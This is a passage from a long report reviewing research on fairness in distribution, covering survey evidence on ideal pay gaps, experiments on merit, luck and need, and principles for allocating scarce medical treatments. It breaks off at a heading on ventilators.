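
The other criticism concerns ratio bias, the tendency to see a ratio as larger when it is expressed in large numbers. The gap between salaries of 25,000 and 200,000 dollars may look enormous, while "8 times as much" sounds modest. Someone who settles on 200,000 dollars when asked for a salary might accept 20 times as much, or 500,000 dollars, when asked for a multiple.

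Pedersen and Mutz tested both ideas on 577 American online workers in 2014. Half answered in dollars and half in multiples of an average employee's pay. Within each half, some first estimated current pay, some gave their ideals first, and some learned the real figures before answering. The table shows the average ideal ratios, converted from the logarithms they report. Using logarithms keeps a few huge answers from dominating the averages.

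| Condition | Asked in dollars | Asked in multiples |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated current pay first | 7 | 33 |
| Gave ideal pay first | 6 | 20 |
| Learned real pay first | 20 | 40 |

Asking in multiples and supplying the real figures each raised the ideal ratio considerably. Question order made no reliable difference, so the ISSP could not solve the problem just by asking about ideals first. People probably think of current pay even when they aren't asked to estimate it.

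But learning the real figures differs somewhat from hearing an arbitrary number, because a person who discovers how much chief executives earn may reasonably conclude that a firm could not hire one for 7 times a worker's pay. Kiatpongsan and Norton mention that the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's kept a 5 to 1 pay limit for 16 years and dropped it in 1995, when it could not find an executive who would accept it. The experiment cannot separate this kind of learning from anchoring. It also tested only Americans, whereas the ISSP covers countries where people have very different ideas of what a chairman earns.

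Pedersen and Mutz reanalysed the answers of 23,096 ISSP respondents from 2009. They also found that among people whose ideal pay ratio was larger than their estimated one, 72 per cent still agreed that income differences in their country were too large. Pedersen and Mutz see this as a sign that the ratios are poor measures of what people want. But a country's income differences also involve landlords, heirs and the unemployed, and a person could object to those differences while thinking that chairmen deserve more.

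The general question has a weakness too, because people judge the differences in their own countries. Bechert and Osberg note that an American left-winger and a Norwegian right-winger might want the same distribution and still disagree about whether those differences are too large. In 2019, 71 per cent of Americans and 66 per cent of Norwegians agreed that they were, but researchers can infer little from this about the gap either group would accept. To learn that, they need to ask about numbers of some kind, and Pedersen and Mutz recommend giving every respondent the same true figures first. In their experiment, ideal ratios collected that way had a correlation of 0.34 with answers to 25 questions about inequality, compared with 0.12 or 0.13 for ratios collected in other ways.

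### What survives the criticism

People in all 40 countries wanted a gap smaller than the present one but larger than zero, and both ways of asking about wealth found the same preference. Even the version of the pay question that produced the largest ideal ratios gave an average of 40 to 1, far below the real American ratio. The criticisms do undermine the exact figures. The claim that Americans want chief executives to earn 7 times a worker's pay is unreliable, because a different wording would have given 20 or 33. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, since a larger ideal ratio in one country may partly reflect a belief that chairmen there already earn more.

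The answers are also hard to match to a rule of division. People who want a chairman to earn 4.6 times a worker's pay are not applying equality, but they could be applying equity, compromising between merit and need, or guessing at what is realistic. In Kiatpongsan and Norton's data, 77 per cent of respondents said that how hard a person works is essential or very important in deciding pay. Yet the median ideal ratio was 4.8 among those who called it essential and 5.0 among the few who called it not important at all, so believing that hard work should be rewarded seems almost unrelated to how large people think the reward should be.

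## The claim that people want fair inequality, not equality

In surveys on pay and wealth, people want smaller gaps than the ones they think exist, but few want no gap at all. The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom offered an explanation in *Nature Human Behaviour* in April 2017. They argued that people are bothered by economic unfairness, which often accompanies inequality, and not by inequality itself. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study finds people are bothered by economic unfairness, not inequality*, they concluded that "humans naturally favour fair distributions, not equal ones", and that when the two clash people prefer "fair inequality over unfair equality".

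Their argument has four steps:

1. In laboratory games people often divide money equally, but nobody in those games has done anything to deserve more than anybody else.
2. When one person has worked harder or produced more, people give that person more, and even young children do this.
3. When researchers ask people to describe an ideal distribution of wealth, they describe an unequal one.
4. So what troubles people about real economies is unfairness, and they would accept inequality that came about fairly.

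### Equal splits of money nobody earned

The first step is right that an equal split of a windfall doesn't show a liking for equality. A model in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) makes the point precisely. Two workers compete, one gets all the money, and a spectator who can't see how they performed may move some of it. Let f be the share the spectator thinks fair for the worse performer, and π the probability that the winner performed better. A spectator who wants to come as close as possible to the fair division then gives the loser:

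loser's share = π × f + (1 − π) × (1 − f)

Suppose f is 0.2. If the winner certainly did better, the loser gets 20 per cent. If there is a 75 per cent chance that the winner did better, the loser gets 35 per cent. If a coin toss picked the winner, π is 0.5 and the loser gets 50 per cent whatever the value of f, so even a spectator who would give the better worker everything divides the prize equally.

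An essay on Evonomics that makes the same case also claims there is no evidence that people naturally value equality for its own sake. That doesn't follow from the games, because an egalitarian would also divide a windfall equally. Epper et al. describe people who will pay to reduce inequality even when they are ahead, but such tests usually involve unearned money too. Better evidence that some people value equality for its own sake comes from the 60-country experiment, where about a quarter of people divided equally even when one worker had done better.

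The same experiment also gives an opposite reason to doubt the first step. Neither worker in the lottery treatment deserved more, yet more than a third of people would leave everything with the winner. Starmans and her colleagues could answer that these people think a fair draw entitles the winner to the money. But if any gap that people accept counts as fair, no experiment could be evidence against the claim that people accept only fair gaps.

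### What a narrow win is worth

The best evidence for the second step comes from winner-take-all competitions, where the winner gets the whole prize, however close the runner-up. Björn Bartling, Alexander Cappelen and three colleagues showed spectators the performance and earnings of a winner and a runner-up, and asked how much money to move between them. More than 7,000 Americans took part. About a third moved nothing, and winners kept about two thirds of the money on average, according to NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026). Spectators accepted clearly more inequality when the winner had won by performance rather than luck, even by the smallest possible margin. They accepted only a little more when the margin was larger.

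*Fairness in Winner-Take-All Markets* (Bartling et al., 2025) found the same patterns in a follow-up designed to check whether spectators had understood what the margin was. The follow-up was planned with 3,000 spectators. A third would answer extra comprehension questions, and another third would see the two workers' results alongside those of all the other workers. A laboratory experiment with Norwegian business students also found the same patterns.

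Many Americans will evidently accept an extreme gap if somebody won it. But if a third of spectators gave the winner everything and the average share for the winner was two thirds, the remaining spectators gave the winner about half on average (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3). Presumably few of them gave the runner-up more than the winner, so most must have divided the money equally or nearly so. The figures are rounded, but they are less helpful to the claim because they look more like a population split between giving the winner everything and dividing equally than one that agrees on a fair gap.

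The spectators do not seem to have been applying equity either. Most seem to have rewarded winning rather than the margin of victory. Scores in the follow-up ran from 0 to 24, and under equity the margin should matter a great deal, because proportional shares would give the winner 52 per cent after a 13–12 result and 83 per cent after a 20–4 result.

Sometimes two meritocratic principles conflict. Suppose that A and B each make 12 units, C makes 6, and their employer has a single bonus to give. If A gets it, A earns more than C, as A deserves, but also more than B, who did just as well. If nobody gets it, A and B earn the same, as they should, but so do A and C. Preferring fair inequality to unfair equality doesn't settle the choice, because either option makes A's pay fair relative to one coworker and unfair relative to the other. Dwenger, Sjursen and Vietz (2024), in *What is fair?*, call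 the two principles fair inequality (paying better performers more) and fair equality (paying equal performers the same), and had Americans choose between them. Preferences varied widely, and people gave up substantial amounts of their own money to get the principle they preferred. Republicans were more likely to choose fair inequality.

### An income floor behind the veil of ignorance

The third step relies on Norton and Ariely's survey, but its respondents also wanted far less inequality than they thought existed, so "people prefer inequality" is a misleading summary. The meaning of "equality" is also in question. In the comments on *The poverty of psychology* (2017), a Crooked Timber blog post criticizing the paper, Chris Bertram pointed out that for the philosopher G. A. Cohen, equality might require paying somebody 50 dollars more to make up for an arduous job. A test that counts only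 equal incomes as equality would classify that kind of egalitarian as preferring inequality.

Survey respondents know roughly where they stand in the income distribution, and this may affect which distribution they call ideal. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. He argued that they would then accept only those inequalities that make the worst-off group as well off as possible. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer turned this into an experiment, which they describe in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Students in groups of five discussed four principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them according to the principle the group had picked.

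Made-up incomes for three equally likely classes show how the principles differ.

| Society | Low | Middle | High | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Y | 15 | 30 | 60 | 35 |
| Z | 20 | 25 | 30 | 25 |

Maximising the average income selects X. Maximising the lowest income, which is Rawls's principle, selects Z. The other two principles maximise the average subject to a limit. A floor of 15 under the lowest income selects Y, and a cap of 20 on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes selects Z.

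Roughly four in five groups chose the floor, and hardly any chose Rawls's principle. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa found the same preference in Poland, and later experiments in Australia and South Korea gave broadly similar results. The participants were all students, but agreement across such different economies is still impressive, especially as Poland was only just leaving communism.

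People who don't know their own position do choose unequal societies, as Starmans and her colleagues would expect. But chance decided who would be rich in the experiment, so nobody deserved more than anyone else, and the first step implies that people in that situation should prefer equal shares. The groups accepted inequality because it raised the average, and they limited it because someone might end up with too little to live on. People can therefore prefer an unequal society out of concern for efficiency and need, without considering who has earned what.

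The groups also had to say how high the floor should be, because the principle doesn't specify it. In the example, a floor of 10 selects X, a floor of 15 selects Y and a floor of 20 selects Z, so three groups could agree on the principle and still each choose a different society.

### Whether unfairness is what bothers people

Workplaces offer a good test of the fourth step because the same pay gap can have a visible justification or none. Fehr and Wu cite an experiment in India by Emily Breza and colleagues, in which unequal pay among comparable workers substantially reduced effort and cooperation. The workers accepted gaps tied to output, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Why do people care about inequality?* emphasises. The institute is a free-market think tank with an interest in the conclusion, but the finding fits the claim and comes from real jobs outside the West.

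Fehr and Wu report that people consider inequality among their co-workers, or among people with the same education, considerably more unfair than inequality in the country as a whole. If only unfairness bothered people, a small gap at work might bother them more than much of the inequality that economists measure.

Studies disagree about whether people who care more about fairness also give more support to redistribution through taxes and benefits. If people object to inequality because it is unfair, those who care most about fairness should be the keenest to reduce it. Sznycer et al. (2017) tested this in the United States, Britain, India and Israel, and found that compassion, envy and expected personal gain predicted support for redistribution, but a taste for fairness did not. Laurenz Günther and Timo Freyer found that Americans who redistributed more as spectators also gave more support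 to every redistributive policy they were asked about, including estate taxes and unemployment insurance. The two studies probably measured different things, since a spectator's choice shows which gaps a person accepts, not how much that person cares about fairness in general.

Support for redistribution is an imperfect sign of what people think is fair. IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025) reviews the idea that people object to national governments redistributing income or wealth, not to redistribution itself. However, restoring people's trust in government does not seem to increase their demand for redistribution.

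### Merit when people did not start equal

So far, this report has treated who the better worker is as a clear fact. Outside the laboratory, how hard people work depends partly on how well hard work pays, and it pays some people much better than others. In *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) ran a series of experiments with about 9,000 people to study how Americans judge effort when its rewards are unequal.

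A lottery set workers' pay for a simple task at either 50 cents or 10 cents per item. In one condition they learned their rate before starting, and those on the high rate completed about three times as many items. In the other they knew only the odds while they worked, so the rate they drew couldn't affect how hard they worked. If the spectators who divided the payment between two workers made allowances for discouragement, they would give the low-rate worker more in the first condition for the same amount of work. But they rewarded effort the same way in both conditions, and the sample was large enough to rule out an extra reward of even 0.8 per cent of the total payment.

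Spectators understood that the rate affects effort. If anything, they slightly overestimated the effect, and drawing their attention to it just before they decided made no difference. Their decisions did change when they had reliable information about how much this particular worker would have done at the high rate. Without it, they went by the work they could see. Such information is rarely available in real life, so people who faced worse conditions are usually judged by what they did under them.

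Even with the information, spectators disagreed. Suppose A completes 30 items at 50 cents each and earns 15 dollars, while B completes 10 at 10 cents each and earns 1 dollar. B would have completed 20 at 50 cents. The table shows how people with each view would divide the 16 dollars and Andre's estimate of how common each view is.

| View | Share of Americans | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
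| Libertarian | 16% | $15.00 | $1.00 |
| Meritocrat who counts actual work | 40% | $12.00 | $4.00 |
| Meritocrat who counts work under equal conditions | 28% | $9.60 | $6.40 |
| Egalitarian | 15% | $8.00 | $8.00 |

More than four in five Americans therefore accept a gap between A and B, but the gap they consider fair ranges from 3.20 to 14 dollars. Telling them to aim for fair inequality would not help them agree on its size. Even the two kinds of meritocrat disagree by more than 2 dollars on each worker's pay.

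Andre also described more familiar situations, including one in which a Black employee doesn't work hard for a promotion because he faces discrimination and has no chance of getting it. Although 81 per cent of respondents called the circumstances unfair, 96 per cent called the unequal outcome fair.

In *They Never Had a Chance* (Dong, Huang and Lien, 2022), two workers took a knowledge test, and the one with more correct answers earned 6 dollars. In one version, one worker's study material left out information needed for the test. In another, one worker could see only some of the questions. More than 2,000 people took part. Spectators equalised the workers' pay more often in these versions than when both workers had the same chance, but less often than when pure luck decided who was paid. They equalised more often when the study material was bad than when questions were missing.

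Dong's result probably differs from Andre's because Dong's workers were equally motivated but one couldn't score as well, while Andre's low-rate workers could have worked hard and chose not to. People seem to excuse a lack of opportunity more readily than a lack of effort, even when both have the same kind of cause. In a related experiment by Drucker, some people compensated workers who had been given harder tasks, but most still accepted the gap in performance.

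People's concern about unequal opportunity also has limits. Dong and colleagues told some spectators that they could find out whether the workers' opportunities had been unequal by completing a tedious number-checking task. About half declined, and they redistributed as much as those who completed the task.

A person can also benefit from somebody else's merit. In *Passive Inequality and the Dilemma of Meritocracy*, Günther and Freyer had 543 Americans divide 10 dollars either between two workers or between two people whose real-life friends had done the work. When a random draw had set the initial shares, they removed about 80 per cent of the gap. They removed 5 per cent when the shares were proportional to the workers' own effort, and only 8 per cent when the shares were proportional to the friends' effort.

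In that last case neither recipient had done anything, so dividing the money by their own merit would give each 5 dollars. Many spectators reasoned that neither had earned the money, and that the harder worker would want it to go to his or her friend. The experiment can't settle what people think of inheritance, because the sums are far too small and the workers didn't choose to give anything away. Still, many people seem to accept an unearned advantage if someone else earned it first, even though the person who benefits had no control over it.

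### How far the claim travels

Nearly all the evidence on narrow wins, unequal pay rates and friends' earnings comes from Americans, and for them the claim is roughly right. Most accept earned inequality but object to inequality that comes from chance, and few want equal incomes regardless of what people do. The averages from the 60-country experiment also support the claim.

Spectators in China and India differed from Americans on which inequalities are fair, although the claim that "humans naturally favour fair distributions" suggests that people everywhere agree. An American who learns that a fortune came from luck has a reason to object to it, while many people in China and India may not. Fehr and Wu think such differences help explain why similar levels of inequality cause conflict in some societies and not in others.

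The claim also makes merit the only alternative to equality, but the students who chose an income floor were protecting whoever ended up at the bottom, whether or not that person had worked.

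## When need competes with merit

An income floor protects people in need, but someone has to determine how much they need. That is harder than counting the units A and B made, because often only the person in need knows the amount, and that person gains by exaggerating. Among foragers who share on request, the person in need asks, while in medicine a doctor can measure the need. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, avoid the problem by assuming that everyone tells the truth.

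Honest people can disagree about what counts as a need. Yaari and Bar-Hillel use the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. The sculptor may need the materials or just have expensive tastes, and if the sculptures are good, the claim may be based on productivity instead.

### Grapefruit and avocados

Yaari, an economist, and Bar-Hillel, a psychologist, made up a problem in which need is easy to measure. Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and they care only about getting as much of a certain vitamin as possible. Jones absorbs 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith absorbs 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. They can't trade afterwards.

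Smith should clearly have all the avocados, which provide 600 milligrams. If Jones gets g grapefruit, both get the same amount of the vitamin when:

100 × g = 600 + 50 × (12 − g)

The solution is g = 8, which gives each of them 800 milligrams. Splitting both fruits equally would give them only 600 each. Giving Jones all the grapefruit produces the largest total, 1,800 milligrams, but Jones gets twice as much as Smith.

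Yaari and Bar-Hillel added the problem to the end of the Hebrew University's entrance examination and asked applicants to choose the most just of five divisions. Of 163 respondents, 82 per cent gave Jones 8 grapefruit, 8 per cent split both fruits equally, and 2 per cent chose the largest total.

Other applicants got versions in which Smith's body absorbed less, or in which the two men had different tastes. In the taste version, Jones detests avocados and would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either fruit. The numbers are the same as in the vitamin version, so a rule based only on the numbers would divide the fruit the same way.

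| Version | Smith's benefit per fruit (Jones gets 100 per grapefruit) | Jones's grapefruit if both benefit equally | Chose that division | Gave Jones all the grapefruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 50 mg | 8 | 82% | 2% |
| Need | 20 mg | 4 | 82% | 3% |
| Need | 9.1 mg | 2 | 38% | 12% |
| Taste | 50 cents | 8 | 28% | 35% |
| Taste | 20 cents | 4 | 6% | 47% |

Most people gave Smith more fruit to compensate when his body absorbed less from it, but hardly anyone did when he merely liked the fruit less.

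The third row shows that people limit how much weight they give to need. When Smith gets only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, equal benefit requires Jones to give up 10 of the 12 grapefruit. Instead, 27 per cent of respondents split the grapefruit 6 each. That split leaves Jones with four more grapefruit than equal benefit would, and those four provide 400 milligrams to Jones but would provide only about 36 to Smith. Only 52 people answered this version, and they disagreed about whether such a small gain for Smith justified such a large loss for Jones.

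The setting may have encouraged people to calculate. Yaari and Bar-Hillel admit that examination candidates may have looked for a correct answer, and the vitamin versions listed how much each man would get, so the option with two equal numbers was easy to spot. But lecture audiences answered much the same way, and economists in the United States and Israel gave almost identical answers to the first version.

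Another version involved two vitamins, F in the grapefruit and G in the avocados. Jones needed F, plus half a milligram of G to absorb each milligram of F, while Smith needed only G. The two men could get the same pairs of benefits as in the first version, and they benefited equally if Jones got 4 avocados and Smith got 8. Only 37 per cent chose this, while 38 per cent gave each man 6 avocados, which left Jones with twice Smith's benefit. When both men needed the same fruit, many people apparently preferred to divide it equally.

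### How many others a needy person outweighs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel changed how much Jones had to give up to help Smith. Gaertner (2011), in *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time*, instead changed how many people would have to go without. Students at Osnabrück in Germany decided whether a small society should use a sum of money to educate an intelligent child or to teach a disabled person some very basic skills that would make them less dependent on others. Gaertner then asked what the students would do if the same money could educate two children, then three, then four.

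In 1989, 92 per cent of students chose the disabled person over one child, and in 2003, 86 per cent still did. But the share who chose the disabled person however many children there were fell steadily over the five surveys, from 72 per cent in 1989 to 58, 49, 40 and finally 32 per cent in 2003. Each survey had only 65 to 99 students, but the decline remained after Gaertner adjusted for age, sex, work experience and parents' occupations. He calls the principle of siding with the worse off the "equity axiom", which is a different use of "equity" from shares in proportion to contribution.

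Gaertner suggests that students came to value education more because German universities were short of money and German schools had done badly in international tests, but he had no data to test this. Support for the neediest person fell by 40 percentage points in 14 years at one university, which is a reason to be cautious when comparing countries surveyed at different times. Gaertner knew of nobody who had repeated the fruit problems in later years, so it is unclear whether answers to them would have shifted too.

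### A needy worker and a deserving one

The children in Gaertner's question had done nothing to earn the money. Psychologists have tested need against merit more directly by describing one needy and one deserving person and asking who should get what. According to Morris and Leung, two studies by Virginia Murphy-Berman, John Berman and colleagues (1984 and 1985) found that Indians gave more weight to need than Americans did. Kwok Leung attributed this to scarcity. He argued that where many people lack necessities, protecting the recipient's well-being matters more than keeping the group harmonious, so a collectivist culture favours need over equality.

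Later studies in India don't fit this well. For *Resource, Relationship and Scarcity in Reward Allocation in India*, Krishnan gave 76 female college students stories in which the resource, its scarcity and the relationship between the people varied. The students favoured merit in some cases and need in others, depending mainly on the resource, and scarcity had no significant effect. Krishnan preferred to explain the results by current conditions in India rather than its culture, but reading about scarcity is a weak substitute for living with it, and the sample was small.

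*Fairness in Allocation Decisions* (Hassan and Ahmed, 2019) lists eight Indian studies. Participants favored need in the four published between 1984 and 1994, and either equality or a combination of need and merit in the four published between 1997 and 2001. Indian opinion may have changed, as opinion in Osnabrück did, or researchers may have asked different questions.

Hassan and Ahmed also describe a seven-country study by Ellen Cohn, Susan White and Joseph Sanders (2000). It found a preference for need over merit in Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Russia, and stronger support for merit in France, Spain and the United States. The researchers had predicted this from the first four countries' experience of socialism. Since those countries were also poorer, Leung's scarcity explanation predicts the same result.

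Hassan and Ahmed asked 78 people with work experience in Malaysia how their workplaces would divide leave, a foreign posting, prize money or a loan between a needy employee and a deserving one. The scale ran from 1 (everything to the needy employee) to 5 (everything to the deserving one), with an equal split at 3. Equal division was the most common answer. But someone who thinks the two claims are equally strong would also choose 3, so the answer could reflect a compromise between need and merit rather than a belief in equal shares.

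What is being divided makes a clearer difference. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, employees of Malaysian organisations said that merit usually decided 8 of 12 matters, including promotion. Need came first for training, leave and office space, while merit and need counted together for loans. So an employee could apply merit to promotion and need to training without changing their mind about fairness.

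### When the fairer person seems less nice

In Murphy-Berman and Berman's *Cross-cultural differences in perceptions of distributive justice* (2002), respondents in Hong Kong and Indonesia read about someone who distributed resources by merit or by need, and rated that person's fairness and character. Hong Kong respondents thought that dividing by merit was fairer and more principled, but that the person who did it was less nice, more selfish and less concerned about others. Indonesians thought that dividing by need was fairer and that the person who did it was nicer.

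Respondents in Hong Kong and Indonesia both thought the person who favoured the needy was nicer, but they disagreed about whether that person was also fairer. This makes it harder to interpret studies that only ask people how they would divide a bonus. A Hong Kong respondent who gives more to the needy worker may be putting kindness ahead of fairness, while an Indonesian who makes the same choice may see no conflict between the two.

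Respondents in both places tended to rate the person in the story more favourably for handing out a reward than for making cuts. People may also use different rules for gains and losses. Hassan and Ahmed cite a 2009 study in India by Krishnan and two colleagues, in which equality was the dominant choice for rewards, while need and merit counted equally for punishments. This may be because an equal reward leaves nobody worse off, whereas an equal loss can leave a poor person without enough to live on.

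### Sharing earned money between rich and poor countries

Questionnaires by Gaertner and Lars Schwettmann and by Erik Schokkaert and Kurt Devooght found cultural differences in the importance of need, but respondents gave up no money. *Needs vs entitlements* (Cappelen, Moene and colleagues, 2011; journal version 2013) cites these studies and reports an experiment with real money in which need and earnings conflicted.

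In Norway, Germany, Uganda and Tanzania, 391 students each typed a text for 30 minutes and earned a randomly assigned rate of 5 or 10 cents per correct word. The computer then paired each student with about eight others in turn, and the student divided each pair's combined earnings, knowing the partner's country, output and pay rate. Each student was paid according to one decision by one of the partners. Income per head was 48 times higher in Norway than in Uganda, so the researchers treated the African students as needier.

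The Europeans typed about three times as much, probably because they had more experience with computers. When they were paired with Africans, they gave their partner 32 per cent of the money, slightly more than the roughly 27 per cent the partner had earned on average. They gave European partners only about 69 per cent of what those partners had earned. African students paired with Europeans kept about 58 per cent of the money, although they had earned only 27 per cent.

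The Europeans may have made these gifts because they believed in equal shares, since the Africans had produced less and an equal split would also favour them. To check this, the researchers looked at 90 decisions in which both partners had typed between 350 and 550 words. The Europeans still gave 43 per cent to African partners and 37 per cent to European partners. One European who earned 85 dollars gave everything to each of four African partners, but kept slightly more than half when the partner was European.

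The researchers estimated how much weight each motive had. In their model, a European paired with an African keeps:

y = τ × (fair entitlement) + (1 − τ) × 0 + self-interest

The fair entitlement is what the student would be owed if need didn't matter, whether under an egalitarian, meritocratic or libertarian view. If only need mattered, the student would keep 0. The weight on entitlement relative to need is τ (tau). Suppose the total is 100 dollars, the student thinks 73 is a fair entitlement, and τ is 0.8. The student then thinks it right to keep 0.8 × 73 = 58.40 dollars. If self-interest leads the student to keep 10 dollars more than that, the partner gets 31.60.

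The average τ, the weight people gave to entitlement relative to need, was 0.80 among the Europeans and 0.64 among the Africans. More than half of the Europeans had a τ above 0.95, meaning they gave need almost no weight. Among the Europeans, 17 per cent gave need more weight than entitlement, compared with 34 per cent of the Africans.

These weights depend on the assumption that need alone would require the European to give away everything. A student who ignores earnings and thinks a poorer partner's need justifies only half the money would look in this model like someone who gives earnings substantial weight.

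Each group favoured the principles that paid it better. The Europeans gave less weight to need and included fewer egalitarians. The model predicts that, even with no money of their own at stake, Europeans would give the African partner 45 per cent and Africans would give that partner 56 per cent. Each group's idea of fairness would then favour its own side, beyond the effect of self-interest. The experiment did not test this prediction, because nobody divided money as a spectator. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that egalitarian social and family structures in Uganda and Tanzania may explain part of the difference. African students are rarely the poorest people in their countries, so the experiment probably understates how much people would give to someone in desperate need.

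### A rival rule or a floor

In that model, need affects every division, however much money there is. Need could also set a floor that must be met before another rule applies, like the income floor that students chose behind the veil of ignorance. In *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, Tesfatsion (1985) uses "surplus-egalitarianism" to mean meeting everyone's needs and then dividing the remainder equally. *Empirical Social Choice* (Gaertner and Schokkaert, 2011) includes questionnaire results on "utilitarianism with a floor", which maximises total well-being once everyone has a minimum.

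The table shows how much the difference matters for A and B, who made 8 and 4 units. B needs 9 dollars for medicine.

| Rule | Dividing $12: A, B | Dividing $60: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Equity alone | $8.00, $4.00 | $40, $20 |
| Equity, then raise B to $9 if necessary | $3.00, $9.00 | $40, $20 |
| First $9 to B, then equity for the rest | $2.00, $10.00 | $34, $26 |
| Weight of 0.8 on equity and 0.2 on need | $6.40, $5.60 | $32, $28 |

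With 12 dollars, the weighted rule gives B too little to buy the medicine. With 60 dollars, it gives B 8 dollars more than equity does, even though B's share under equity already covers the medicine. Both versions of the floor always cover the medicine, but only the version that tops B up stops affecting the division once there is plenty of money.

The experiments on need mostly can't distinguish between these rules, because they set no point at which a need was met. More vitamins were always better for Jones and Smith, and no African student needed a particular sum. The veil of ignorance experiments did include a floor, but the students were choosing rules for a whole society, with no particular needy person to consider.

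Surveys give some indirect support to the idea of a floor. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, report that many people reject the principle that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their positions, is always an improvement. Someone who wants everyone to have enough but doesn't mind gaps above that level would reject it, but so would someone who thinks the richer person earned the money. To tell these two motives apart, an experimenter could fix what one person needs and vary how much there is to divide.

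## Who should get scarce medical treatment

Money can be split so that several people get enough, but a ventilator or donor kidney goes to one patient, and another who needs it just as much may die. People who want to allocate treatment by need must therefore decide what kind of need counts.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, argue that no medical criterion is free of value judgements, though officials sometimes present choices about who gets treated as purely clinical. A doctor can estimate which patient will die first without treatment and which is more likely to recover with it, but those estimates don't determine whether urgency or the chance of recovery should matter more.

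### Eight principles and one ventilator

Persad and colleagues sort the principles that people have proposed under four aims, and judge each one.

| Aim | Principle | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery | Use with other principles |
| Treat people equally | First come, first served | Reject |
| Favour the worst off | Sickest first | Reject |
| Favour the worst off | Youngest first | Use with other principles |
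| Maximise total benefit | Save the most lives | Use with other principles |
| Maximise total benefit | Save the most years of life | Use with other principles |
| Promote or reward usefulness | Priority for people whose work helps others | Only in some public health emergencies |
| Promote or reward usefulness | Priority for past sacrifices | Only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

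Lotteries and queues are medical forms of equality. They aim to give patients equal chances because a treatment such as a kidney can't be divided into equal shares. Treating the sickest first and treating the youngest first both respond to need, the first to a patient's present danger and the second to how few years the patient has had. Saving the most lives or years is a different kind of rule, because it is based on the total saved rather than on what any patient lacks. Giving priority to people as a reward for past sacrifices comes closest to merit.

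Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Patient A is 30, arrived second and will die within hours. On the ventilator, A has a 40 per cent chance of surviving and would then live another 50 years. Patient B is 65, arrived first and can wait until tomorrow. B has an 80 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator and would then live another 20 years.

| Rule | Comparison | Who gets the ventilator |
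|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | A has hours, B has a day | A |
| Youngest first | 30 against 65 | A |
| Most lives | 0.4 against 0.8 expected survivors | B |
| Most years of life | 0.4 × 50 = 20 against 0.8 × 20 = 16 | A |
| Queue | B arrived first | B |
| Lottery | Even chances | Either |

The two ways of maximising benefit give different answers here, and the answer based on years of life could easily change with A's chance of surviving. If that chance were 30 per cent, A's expected gain would be 15 years and B would get the ventilator.

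Persad and colleagues reject queues because well-off people hear about treatment sooner, travel faster and find it easier to wait. They reject treating the sickest first partly because it ignores how much the treatment will help, and partly because it assumes the shortage is temporary. If the only ventilator goes to the sicker of two patients and no second one arrives by tomorrow, the other patient will be as close to death as the first is today, and will have missed out only because their illness was a day less advanced.

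Their own proposal, the complete lives system, gives priority to younger people who have not yet had a full life. It also considers prognosis, the number of lives saved, usefulness in emergencies and chance. Critics object that it favours people between 15 and 40 over children and gives little guidance in hard cases. In the ventilator case, for example, A is younger but B is twice as likely to survive, and the system sets no exact weight for age or prognosis.

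### How a choice experiment works

To learn how much weight the public gives to each consideration, researchers often use a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment. Respondents see two invented people, described by the same list of attributes, and pick the one who should get the treatment. A computer sets the attributes at random. The 79-year-olds in the experiment are therefore no richer or sicker on average than the 25-year-olds, and if respondents pick them more often, age must be the reason. The analyst estimates:

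effect of being 79 rather than 25 = share of 79-year-olds chosen − share of 25-year-olds chosen

Suppose everyone is either 25 or 79, and the two ages are equally common. When a pair includes one person of each age, respondents pick the older one 60 per cent of the time. When both are the same age, each wins half the time on average. Overall, respondents choose 55 per cent of the 79-year-olds and 45 per cent of the 25-year-olds, so the effect of age is 10 percentage points. An effect of that size is easy to detect in a large sample, yet 40 per cent of choices between an older and a younger person favour the younger one.

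### Vaccines in 13 countries

Duch, Roope and colleagues (2021), in *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities*, ran an experiment between November 2020 and January 2021. Their 15,536 respondents lived in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Colombia, France, India, Italy, Spain, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each judged eight pairs of people who differed in age, income, occupation, risk of dying from COVID-19, and risk of catching and spreading it.

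Being a key worker, such as a nurse, teacher or police officer, raised a person's chance of being chosen by about 20 percentage points compared with someone who didn't work or could work at home. A high risk of death or of spreading the virus each added about 15 points, and being over 65 rather than 25 added about 10. Respondents in all 13 countries favoured key workers and people at high risk. Those in most countries also favoured people on low incomes, most strongly in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, India and Uganda. The estimates were similar for rich and poor respondents, and for those on the political left and right.

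Respondents in China, unlike those in the other countries, preferred to vaccinate younger people first. Duch and colleagues suggest that their Chinese sample was too young, or that people were wary of giving a new vaccine to the elderly. China's government also vaccinated people aged 18 to 59 before the elderly, so it may have shared this worry.

The experiment can't show whether respondents were following need or benefit, because the people at highest risk of dying usually both need a vaccine most and gain most from it. *Race and resource allocation*, a survey of American and British adults, covered both vaccines and ventilators. Most respondents gave vaccines to people at higher risk of severe illness, but ventilators to patients with a better chance of survival. Both choices could come from a wish to prevent as many deaths as possible.

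### Ventilators, where need and benefit part

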